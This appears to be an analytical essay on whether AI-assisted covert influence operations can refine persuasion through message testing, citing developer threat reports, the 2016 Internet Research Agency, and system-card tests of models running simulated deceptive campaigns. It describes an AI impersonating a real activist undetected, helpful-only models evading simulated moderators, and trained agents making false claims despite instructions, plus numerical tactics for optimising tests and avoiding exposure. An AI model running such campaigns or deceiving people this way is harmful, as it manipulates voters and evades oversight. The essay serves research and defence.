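The Malaysian platform had the most elaborate system for counting likes and views. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform as a political service. The platform combined census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its operators used Claude to build dashboards that tracked the likes and views those accounts generated for each target. The dashboard for one senior official showed figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify.

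The platform's users could also set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. A dashboard that counts views its owner has bought or faked shows only whether the software delivered the order, not whether the messages persuaded anyone.

Fake views also make it harder to tell how many real people a post reached. Suppose one post attracts 3,000 real viewers and another attracts 6,000, and each also gets a million artificial views. The dashboard shows 1,003,000 and 1,006,000, so the post with twice as many real viewers looks only 0.3 percent better. Only an operator with exact records could subtract the fake views.

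The dashboards make more sense as a way to impress customers, because they show a rising number to clients who can't see how many votes a fake account has changed. The company advertised its product as "military-grade" and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

A more informative tally comes from a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user edited status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to one report, the user's unit had published over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3 percent) had received over 300 shares or comments.

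With that many posts, the unit could have learned something about what spreads. If 0.3 percent of posts normally do well, the unit would need about 7,800 posts of each kind to show, by the usual statistical standards, that one kind does well twice as often as another. So 50,000 posts would be enough to compare six kinds, if staff had assigned the posts to accounts at random and the shares had come from real people. OpenAI describes no such comparison, and some of the shares and comments may have come from the unit's own fake accounts.

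The unit's campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, included one visible revision. The unit launched a Japanese hashtag in October 2025, and in November a more idiomatic version with the same meaning appeared alongside the same images. OpenAI suspects that the same operators updated it. They were unlikely to be responding to audience reactions, since the most viewed of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views. More likely, someone who knew Japanese told them the first version sounded odd.

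Many operations have the same shortage of reactions. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* (2023) reported that more than 80 percent of the videos from DRAGONBRIDGE, a large Chinese network also known as Spamouflage, had fewer than 100 views. With so few viewers, an operator could produce many variants of a message and still have almost no reactions to compare.

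### "Testing narratives"

In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that Chinese operators were "testing narratives against AI infrastructure". The operators had used ChatGPT to write short comments and make comic strips claiming that data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake posted the comments and comics with links to genuine news stories. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no visible engagement.

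This activity amounts to trying out a theme. OpenAI does not describe the operators comparing different ways of making the claim, or keeping the more successful posts and dropping the rest. The phrase may be a reasonable guess about their intentions, but OpenAI does not show that they ran an experiment.

The same report contains better evidence that these operators at least considered testing. They seem to have worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, and they asked ChatGPT to help with their work reports. One of these reports proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid ads, supported by "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". Doing this with Facebook's own tools could come close to an A/B test, although the platform would still choose who saw each ad. OpenAI doesn't report that any test took place, and it placed the activity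 in the lowest category for reach.

Microsoft had made a similar claim two years earlier in *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content to boost its geopolitical interests* (2024), which described fake accounts that posted about divisive American issues and asked followers for their opinions. Microsoft thought the operators might want to learn which issues divided voters most. Such an informal poll could help an operator choose an issue, but not decide what to say about it.

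### Writing for the boss

Several exposed operations had a system for giving writers feedback, but it came from managers. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator helped run a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The operator used Claude to write scoring criteria for staff, rated their articles against them and asked which employees to keep or dismiss. Staff contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political slant. A writer in that system would learn to please the scorer, regardless of what listeners thought.

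Another Russian user, exposed in OpenAI's February report, wrote articles for African news websites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", a person who does not seem to exist. The user sometimes pasted in a manager's edits and detailed feedback. The people behind a campaign for an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina sent instructions that set targets for output rather than audience response, requiring 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates.

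Even when operators ask for summaries of their channels' activity, they may be reporting to a manager rather than testing messages. One of the users promoting the Burke Institute, the supposed community of experts in Israel, made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. The user then repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. The user may have wanted to track reactions, but the summaries could also have been for a supervisor who can't read German or Polish.

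Reports to superiors can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes a Russian operation in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the operators also took credit for events they had no part in, and OpenAI warns against taking their claims at face value.

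A superior who relied on these reports would be learning partly from invented successes. This is worse than false winners in A/B tests, because a careful tester can estimate how often chance produces a false winner but not how often an employee exaggerates. An AI system that used an operation's own reports as its record of what had worked would have the same problem.

Fraudsters have a much clearer measure of success. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. The scammers gave each target a tracking link and a promotional code, kept a daily list of victims with the amount they hoped to take from each, and monitored how their departments performed. OpenAI reports no randomised test in this case either. But payments are easy to count and hard to misinterpret, so the scammers had a far more reliable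 way to learn which approach worked than someone trying to change opinions about Ukraine would have.

### Operations that answer people

Two of the operations gave an AI model some control over how to interact with real people, which brings them closer to learning from responses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the first, a commercial network that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude decided whether each account should comment on, like, share or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of the content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer steady, moderate political messages to sudden popularity.

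Claude made these decisions according to each account's political persona and the clients' aims. Anthropic does not report that Claude received the results of earlier comments or used them to improve later ones. A system can choose its actions automatically thousands of times without getting better at persuasion. Some researchers forecast swarms of AI accounts that would test and improve their own messages, but no one has shown that the 2025 network did this.

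Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operation that the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile, and to the group's political front. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's official media. The operation used Claude to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved.

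The network also collected data from more than 500 social media channels. It grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, and it analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. Anthropic thinks the grouping was probably meant to help tailor messages. Personalisation has produced only small gains in most large experiments, so the profiles may have done little for persuasion. They could still do great harm, because a record of someone's politics and arrests could be used to target them.

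This is the only case in the table where output clearly changed in response to what people said, since a reply in a conversation depends on the message before it. The operators also kept shared memory files, so lessons from one conversation could in principle have reached the next. But the instructions Anthropic found in these files covered matters such as approved sources, banned words and the group's founding doctrine, rather than lessons from conversations. A committee approved content and reviewers corrected it before it went to managers, so here too the lessons seem to have come from inside the organisation.

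Documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, describe a more ambitious system that gathers social media data, profiles individuals and uses AI personas to send them tailored messages. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. According to the documents, the company had collected information on 117 members of the US Congress and had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building such a network. If the system adjusts its messages as people respond, as its promoters suggest, it would reach the rung of changing output in response. But a company's description of its product is weak evidence that the product works, and the public accounts include no experiment comparing its messages.

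### How far do the operations spread?

Researchers usually describe the success of an influence operation with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a message has spread beyond the accounts that started it. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, set out the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | How far the message has spread | Examples |
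|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan posts; Chinese posts about data centres |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms but only one community | The French agency's sites; the Malaysian platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute; the Rybar posts |
| Four | Mainstream media | The "Manuel Godsin" articles |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | The Russian operation in Latin America |
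| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of these operations |

The scale is useful because investigators can often place an operation on it from public evidence alone. But it measures reach, not persuasion. A false story in a national newspaper may convince nobody, and a private conversation that changes one official's mind may not register on the scale.

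Different raters also seem to apply the scale differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. It put the operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four, largely because a radio station the Russians had founded broadcast the content every day. That rating reflects having a radio station more than an ability to write messages that spread.

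The highest ratings given to exposed operations have risen since developers began publishing them. None of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Russian operation in Latin America was the first OpenAI put in Category Five. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

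Better-tested wording does not seem to explain this operation's reach. It ran a supposed research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI also described an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications. OpenAI put these articles in Category Four, but the operators' batches of social media comments only in Category Two. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns based on fake accounts. Bot Mutiny reports that the same pattern holds across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed.

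Operators like these first have to persuade an editor. When they send articles to a dozen publications, they find out which ones accept them, and this is clearer feedback than a count of views. From the acceptances and rejections, an operator, or an AI system writing the proposals, could learn what editors want, but not whether readers believed the articles.

The Burke Institute took the same approach further. Its website listed famous scholars and published an index that rated countries on their "sovereignty" and favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram, and also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers on academic websites. All this effort went into making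 the source look trustworthy. The social media posts promoting the institute still got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Wider reach does not show whether these operations change opinions. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that their effect on public opinion is still in question.

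### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The best-studied influence operation, run by the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, predates language models that could write convincing posts. The company employed people to pose as Americans on social media before the 2016 US presidential election. According to the US indictment of February 2018, its staff tracked audience size and the likes, comments and reposts they received, and kept reports on individual posts.

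The Internet Research Agency probably adjusted its accounts by trial and error, guided by audience size. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (2018), a report for the US Senate, traced an Instagram account that started with jokes about Kermit the Frog and switched to Homer Simpson before becoming "Army of Jesus", which attracted a large following. Managers also gave orders about content. The US indictment of the agency describes an internal review that criticised the person running a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" for publishing too few posts against Hillary Clinton.

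The agency also bought more than 3,500 Facebook ads for about $100,000, according to the Mueller report, the US special counsel's account of Russian interference. That is about $29 per ad. At the price American campaigns paid in 2020, $29 would buy 11 survey responses, far too few to measure an ad's effect.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's accounts, and most of that exposure was among people who identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

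This is good evidence against a large effect through Twitter, but it can't rule out a small one. If half of 1,500 people had seen the posts and the other half had not, and responses had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more. The average ad in the 2020 presidential race moved people by 0.8 points. The researchers also did not randomise exposure or study Facebook and Instagram, where the agency was very active. Still, the result shows that an organisation can count reactions for years and build large audiences without detectably changing opinion.

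### Who gets caught?

AI developers can read an operation's instructions and drafts, sometimes before anything has been published, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens once an operation goes live. A developer would therefore see an operator ask for ten versions of a post, but might never learn that the operator showed them to different groups unless someone pasted the results into the chatbot and asked for help analyzing them.

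Operators also divide their work among several models. The Chinese police user described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run on their own computers. Whoever wrote the "Manuel Godsin" articles seems to have used Google's Gemini for images. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned in 2024 to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025. Both companies also found signs of the same Russian organisation, Politology, behind different operations, Anthropic in the Central African Republic and OpenAI in Latin America. Each company may be seeing one part of a larger operation.

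Developers also detect only some operations, and they choose which of those to write about. Anthropic says it presents the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. This makes the absence of randomised tests slightly more informative, because an AI model running experiments on an unsuspecting public would be novel enough to report. But the need to detect operations first makes that absence less informative, because a careless operator who floods a platform with similar posts is easier to catch than a patient one who compares a few messages on a small audience.

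Anthropic's two reports and OpenAI's reports of February, June and August 2026 describe 17 operations, none with a randomised comparison. For a rough calculation, suppose that developers would notice and mention half of the operations that run such tests. If one operation in ten ran them, the chance of seeing no mention in 17 cases would be about 42 percent. If half did, the chance would be below 1 percent. Randomised testing is therefore unlikely to be common among the kind of operations that developers catch, but it could easily be occasional. Since the cases are not a random sample, the calculation does not apply to operations that developers rarely or never detect.

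The operators' internal reports are the strongest evidence that testing is rare. A developer reading requests for posts might easily miss an experiment, but staff who had run one would have good reason to tell their superiors. The Chinese police user reported numbers of posts, shares and accounts, and the Russians in Latin America reported news coverage, some of which they had not caused. OpenAI has published only extracts and summaries of these documents, so the unpublished parts could describe a test. The closest thing to an experiment in the published material is the Chinese company's plan to test topics, formats and audiences on Facebook.

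## Can many small attempts prepare a decisive one?

Small attempts can prepare a fraudster for bigger ones, because every payment shows that an approach works. They help much less in swinging an election. An operator who tested messages on a million people could find one about 1.2 percentage points more persuasive than average in a survey, but most of that advantage would probably be gone by election day. Most covert operators also lack the feedback they would need to find such a message.

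### The case for trial and error

An AI agent can write to thousands of strangers at once, and each message that gets no reply wastes only a fraction of a cent. If the agent varies its messages and records which approaches did better, its next attempts can start from those. It could do this without understanding persuasion or planning a campaign, much as farmers improved their crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

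A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose an agent writes 200 messages without knowing which is best, and their true effects have a spread of 0.5 points, as in the earlier examples. If it tests them on a million people and picks the top scorer, it can expect to gain 1.20 points over the average message. An agent that could identify the best message without a test would expect to gain 1.37. Testing alone therefore gets 87 percent of the benefit of perfect judgement, at least for choosing among finished messages.

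In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious forecast of this kind. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they post, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. They expect that "with sufficient signals" swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions far faster than people could. They also suggest that agents could run thousands of experiments an hour and use the responses to infer how people will vote. In their view, the Russian operation of 2016 shows that earlier operators were limited by their reliance on human staff, who cost money, work slowly and can try only so many things.

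The article is a forecast, not an experiment, and its claim depends heavily on the condition "with sufficient signals". An agent that needs only one person out of thousands to say yes can succeed without learning anything from earlier attempts. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the agent has a 95 percent chance of at least one success after 3,000 attempts. But if success depends on one election or one official's decision, earlier attempts help only if they teach the agent something it can use there.

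Many small attempts can prepare a decisive one only if five conditions hold. The feedback has to measure persuasion, not just engagement, and there has to be enough of it. The lessons have to apply to the later audience and moment, and a person or system has to retain them. The trials also must not expose the operation or make people harder to persuade.

### Engagement as a guide to persuasion

There is little direct evidence on how closely engagement tracks persuasion, since tests usually measure one or the other. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Views of the Rybar posts depended largely on how many followers each account had, and OpenAI thinks targeted ads drove much of the engagement in the dating scam. An agent would learn more from these figures about accounts and advertising than about wording.

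People's ratings of how persuasive they find a message correlate at only 0.41 with their attitudes or intentions, according to the meta-analysis that Simchon and colleagues cite. Likes and shares measure persuasiveness less directly than ratings do, so their correlation is presumably lower.

Engagement can still be worth using as a poor guide to persuasion because the data costs so little. Suppose an operator has enough views to measure the engagement of 10,000 posts precisely, and engagement correlates at 0.2 with persuasive effect. Picking the most engaging post would gain about 0.39 points over the average post. A small campaign gains as much by surveying 5,000 people about ten ads, so on these numbers an operator who can't survey anyone could do as well.

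This calculation assumes that the correlation is positive and that it holds for the most extreme posts as well as for ordinary ones. Either assumption could be false. The most shared of 10,000 posts may be one that people share to mock it. If the correlation is negative, choosing by engagement makes the message worse. A correlation that held before can also disappear under harder optimisation, as happened when Liu and colleagues doubled the reward for turn-by-turn progress and their model won over fewer simulated listeners.

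Engagement is a much better guide for an operator who only wants attention. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, report that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. Their article introduces an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who helped track invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had spread, from social media into Google searches. For a campaign with that aim, a rise in searches is success, so trial and error could work well. The operators would learn how to get a subject discussed, though that may not change anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy.

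### What a million people can teach

Suppose now that an operator can measure persuasion itself, on a million people. Responses have a standard deviation of 20 points and the messages' true effects have a spread of 0.5, as before. The operator divides the million people equally among the messages and picks the top scorer. The gain formula from the earlier section gives these results, in percentage points:

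| Messages tested | People per message | Winner's true lead over the average message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 3,333 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

The best number of messages is about 200, and beyond that the gain falls. With a million different messages, each person's response is almost entirely noise, so the operator learns almost nothing from a million trials. This is a problem for the forecast of millions of small tests. A swarm can write messages at machine speed, but it still has to wait for people to read them, and a million comparisons of two messages, with 500 people per message, would take a billion people.

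A million useful responses are also hard to get. At $2.50 each, they would cost $2.5 million. Of 8,000 people asked to talk politics with an AI, only 73 agreed. At that rate, an operator who relied on conversations would have to approach about 110 million people to get a million responses.

Operators can gain more from the same million people by testing in two rounds instead of splitting them equally among the messages. If they show 1,000 messages to 500 people each, then show the best 50 to another 10,000 people each, the expected gain rises from 1.0 point to about 1.4.

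Testers can pool results from similar messages. For example, 10,000 messages could be built from four parts, such as the opening, argument, speaker and tone, with ten options for each part. If 100 people see each message, 100,000 see each option. If the effects of the parts add up, choosing the best option for every part gains about 1.5 points, three times the gain from treating the messages as unrelated.

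The effects of real messages are harder to predict from their parts. In the Swayable archive, the main features that Hewitt and colleagues examined explained between none and a third of the variation in the ads' effects. Pooling would gain 0.8 points if the four parts explained a third of the variation, and nothing if they explained none of it.

The spread is the most uncertain number. The 0.5-point figure comes from video ads that professionals made for real campaigns, and the effects of messages from a language model may vary more or less. An equal split could gain at most about 0.5 points if the spread is 0.25 points, and at most about 2.8 points if it is 1 point. Halving the spread more than halves the gain, because smaller differences are also harder to detect.

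All these figures treat each person as a separate trial, which doesn't suit the tactic that worries Schroeder and colleagues most. They fear that swarms will make a view look like common opinion by having many seemingly independent accounts repeat it. People in the same community see the same accounts and influence one another, so an operator would have to compare whole communities. Suppose the million people belong to 1,000 communities of 1,000 people each, and differences between communities account for 1 percent of the variance in responses. Then

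equivalent number of independent people = 1,000,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 91,000

and the best possible gain from an equal split falls to about 0.8 points, with 30 to 50 versions. A false consensus might persuade people better than any single message, but it would be harder to improve by trial.

### Building on earlier winners

An agent could write new messages based on the winner of the last test, much as farmers sowed seeds from their best plant and then selected again from the new crop. Lessons might accumulate over these repeated rounds.

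In a simple model, the operator splits the million people into ten rounds of 100,000. In each round, the operator tests 40 new messages based on the previous winner, with fresh variation, again with a spread of 0.5 points. One round gains 0.84 points. On average, the new messages inherit some share of the previous winner's lead.

| Share of the lead that new messages inherit | Lead after ten rounds |
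|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| One third | 1.3 |
| Half | 1.7 |
| 90 percent | 5.5 |
| All | 8.4 |

If each round's new messages keep a third of the previous winner's advantage, ten rounds work about as well as testing 200 unrelated messages at once. If they keep nearly all of it, small gains compound into a very large one. An agent that could do this would be far more dangerous than one that only picks the best of its drafts.

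The favourable rows require new versions of a winning message to keep most of its lead and still vary widely in effect, which rarely happen together. Changing a few words preserves most of the lead, but the new versions then barely differ from one another. If their spread is only 0.1 points, ten rounds gain about 0.5 points in total, even if every version keeps the whole lead. A bolder rewrite restores the variety but may lose whatever made the original work, because nobody can reliably say why an ad won and so the writer doesn't know which part to keep.

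The reward model in the UK experiments brought only modest gains. Those gains came from one round of learning, and more rounds might add to them, but people's opinions on a given question can shift only so far, so further rounds must eventually stop helping.

### From practice to the real occasion

Some lessons last for months, like the ranking of the policy ads that Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed. Others stop working sooner, like the Obama team's email tricks, or fail with a newer model, like the instruction to use facts and evidence. An operator can't tell in advance whether a lesson will last.

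Persuasion also gets harder as an election approaches. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected, contact in the last two months had an average effect of 0.13 points. If the spread of effects across messages is still about half the average, or 0.065 points, the best of 200 messages tested on a million people would beat the average message by only about 0.16 points, assuming the messages rank the same in the test as in the election. The operator would then gain about 1,600 extra votes for every million voters it reached, or 800 if the two rankings correlated at 0.5. That could decide a very close race, but not one in which the candidate was two points behind.

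Practice on a crowd helps even less when the decisive attempt is aimed at one person. A lead of 1.2 points means 12,000 more people persuaded in a million, but at best it raises the chance of persuading a particular official from, say, 20 percent to 21.2 percent. Ways of holding a conversation may differ more in persuasiveness than finished ads do. In the UK experiments, the combination of model, instructions and training that looked most persuasive beat the average combination by 6.5 points. Even if that whole lead carried over, the chance would rise only to 26.5 percent, and the official would probably still say no.

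The official is also unlikely to resemble the practice audience. Professional decision-makers expect lobbying, and they have colleagues who will ask why they changed their minds. An agent can try a new opening on each of a thousand strangers, but the official will remember a clumsy first approach. The agent's best preparation might be to learn about the official rather than to practise on others.

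### Keeping the lesson

Lasting memory is technically the easiest condition to meet, because a text file is enough. Schroeder and colleagues include it in their definition of a swarm, and the operators of the Iranian exile network already shared memory files.

Keeping an accurate record is harder, especially when staff exaggerate their successes, as the Russian operators in Latin America did. A useful record also has to include failures. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 messages, 800 of which mention money, and 100 succeed, 80 of which mention money. Mentioning money made no difference, since 10% of messages succeeded with or without it, but a record of only the successes could suggest that it helped. People who report to a boss have a strong incentive to leave out the 900 failures. An agent that logs its attempts automatically lacks that incentive, which may be its main advantage over a human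 organisation.

### What the trials cost

The argument for trial and error depends on failed messages doing almost no harm to the sender. In a candidate's own campaign, they do little harm beyond irritating some voters. In a covert operation, each message also carries a small risk that someone will recognise it as part of the operation.

Suppose each message carries a one in a million risk of exposing the operation, and that the risks are independent. After a million messages, the operation has a 37 percent chance of remaining undiscovered. If the risk is one in 100,000, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. Nobody knows the real figures, and the risks are not independent, since investigators who find one account often find others through it. But a risk too small to notice in one attempt can be very large over the million attempts that the argument assumes.

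Trials can also use up the audience's goodwill. People who get five political texts a day stop reading them. Schroeder and colleagues point to growing scepticism about unverified content and expect some people to retreat into private groups, which would leave an operator with fewer people to test on. But the evidence that audiences become more resistant is mixed. When Carrella and colleagues warned people about personality-matched ads, the ads kept their advantage.

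Some operators may not mind exposure. According to the Science article, exposing a manipulation campaign can sow as much confusion as a successful deception. An operator who mainly wants people to distrust what they read can therefore benefit from a failed trial that makes the news, and has little need to learn which messages persuade.

### Why fraud is different

Fraudsters get much better feedback than political influence operations do, as the romance scam in OpenAI's February report shows. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted men who clicked on the scam's ads. Staff then pressed them to make a series of increasingly large payments. OpenAI thinks the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, though it could not verify the scammers' own figures.

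The scammers could tell from each payment how far they had got with that victim. Money was also their goal, so they didn't need a substitute measure such as clicks. The differences between approaches can also be large. It takes about 430 targets per approach to show that getting money from 10 percent of targets is better than getting it from 5 percent, compared with about 25,000 viewers per ad to show that one political ad beats another by half a point.

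Fraudsters also don't depend on the outcome of a single day. They practice on the same scams that earn their income. If an approach stops working, their income falls, and they can change the approach after losing a few days' takings.

Each election produces only one result, and thousands of things besides an operator's messages affect it. Suppose those other influences move a candidate's share of the vote up or down by about 3 points. An operator relying only on election results would need about 5,500 elections with each approach to find out whether one gained 0.16 points more than the other. So political operators must learn from surveys or engagement, which have the problems described above.

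As with fraud, the results of political fundraising come quickly and are easy to count, which is why the Obama team could learn so much from its emails. If AI agents learn persuasion by trial and error, they will probably become good at getting money out of people well before they become good at changing votes.

### Can a model run the campaign itself?

So far it has made little difference whether a person or an AI agent does the learning. When a human operator does it, the model writes drafts, and the operator reads the results and decides what to try next. This is slow, but the operator may notice that the likes came from fake accounts, or that a popular post is helping the other side. An agent can complete the same cycle in minutes, but it may simply try to raise whatever metric it is given.

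An agent can also learn methods that nobody asked for. The models that El and Zou trained on simulated voters made more false statements in campaign material, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. A campaign that intends to be honest could therefore end up with an agent that makes false claims.

The operators whom AI developers have exposed mostly did the thinking themselves, but developers also test whether a model could run an operation without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which accompanied the company's most capable model in April, introduced such a test. The model gets tools for posting on simulated social media platforms, where moderators and opponents obstruct it. It has to run one campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and another to inflame divisions between groups. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the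 model, with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, reports that Mythos Preview met 59.5 percent of 70 criteria in the voting campaign and 42.1 percent in the other. The older Claude Opus 4.6 met 54.4 and 33.7 percent. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of false identities well by itself. The ordinary version, with its full safety training, refused from the start.

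Anthropic later made the test longer and harder. The simulated campaign now lasts several weeks, and the platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports each model's median score, out of 32 points, over eight attempts at the highest difficulty. All the models are helpful-only versions.

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
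|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores can't be compared with the percentages from April because the scoring changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, places that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 and above Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is no longer the company's strongest model. The card for its successor, Mythos 5.2, also has a section on influence campaigns, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

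Anthropic sorts models into two risk tiers. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half the groundwork for a campaign that would normally take several skilled groups. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

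Mythos 5.1's scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish it from a more capable one. The test also used Claude to simulate the people the model tried to influence, so it can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

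That caution is justified for persuasion, especially since simulated listeners tend to be persuaded too easily. It is less convincing for the practical work of running an operation, because a model that earns about 90 percent of the available points despite bans and posting limits can evidently keep a simulated campaign going. The retry argument began with an agent that can't plan a campaign and has to find one by chance. That description is becoming outdated for the strongest models, which would now use trial and error to supplement their planning.

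The operations exposed so far provide little evidence of what such models would do if operators used them. In all but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the operators used the company's smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos.

The test also does not show whether an agent learns to persuade. The model can track how its posts perform and could adjust them, but it is scored on carrying out the campaign. Anthropic does not report whether messages from the final week were more persuasive than those from the first.

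A developer could test whether many small attempts prepare a decisive one by running two copies of the same model with consenting volunteers as the audience. One copy would get the true results of its messages, while the other would get the same results shuffled, so that it could learn nothing from them. New volunteers would then read the final messages from both copies, and any difference in persuasive effect would come from what the first copy had learned. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 6,300 new volunteers per copy, or roughly $31,000 at the price campaigns pay for survey responses.

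## How can covert testing be noticed or restricted?

Companies have a better chance of noticing a covert test if they share information, because each usually sees only part of it. Few rules apply to testing itself; most cover the published message, the channel or the use of personal data. Rules against fake identities come closest to addressing the problem, which is concealment, because the same test is lawful and ordinary when a campaign runs it openly.

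### Who sees what

To recognise a message test, an outsider would have to see the different versions of the message, who received each one and how those people reacted. Hardly anyone except the tester sees all of this.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Instructions and drafts, sometimes before publication | Who received each version and how they reacted |
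| Social media platform | Accounts, timing, who saw each post, likes and replies | The instructions behind the posts, and activity elsewhere |
| Ad library | Paid versions and their sponsor | Unpaid posts, emails and private messages |
| Survey company | The versions it tests and people's answers | Whether the client will publish under a false name |
| Member of the public | One version | The existence of other versions |

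Private conversations are especially hard to observe. Campaign texting bots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News, and none of them appears in an ad library.

Covert message testing is hard to notice because no single message shows that it shares a hidden sender with the others, and only the operator has records comparing them. If an operator tries ten arguments about electricity prices in ten online communities, each community sees one person complaining about prices. The AI developer sees a request for ten versions of a text, a common request from copywriters. Even a platform that hosts all ten communities sees ten accounts making different points, as real people do.

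Sharing information helps companies because several weak signs together can be stronger evidence than one. Suppose one in 1,000 groups of accounts is covertly coordinated, and a company notices a sign in one group that is four times as common in covert groups as in genuine ones. The chance that the group is covert rises to only 0.4 percent, too low to justify a ban. If five companies each notice an independent sign of the same strength in that group, the chance rises to about 51 percent. The gain is smaller if the signs have a common innocent cause, such as a news story that sets off real protests on every platform.

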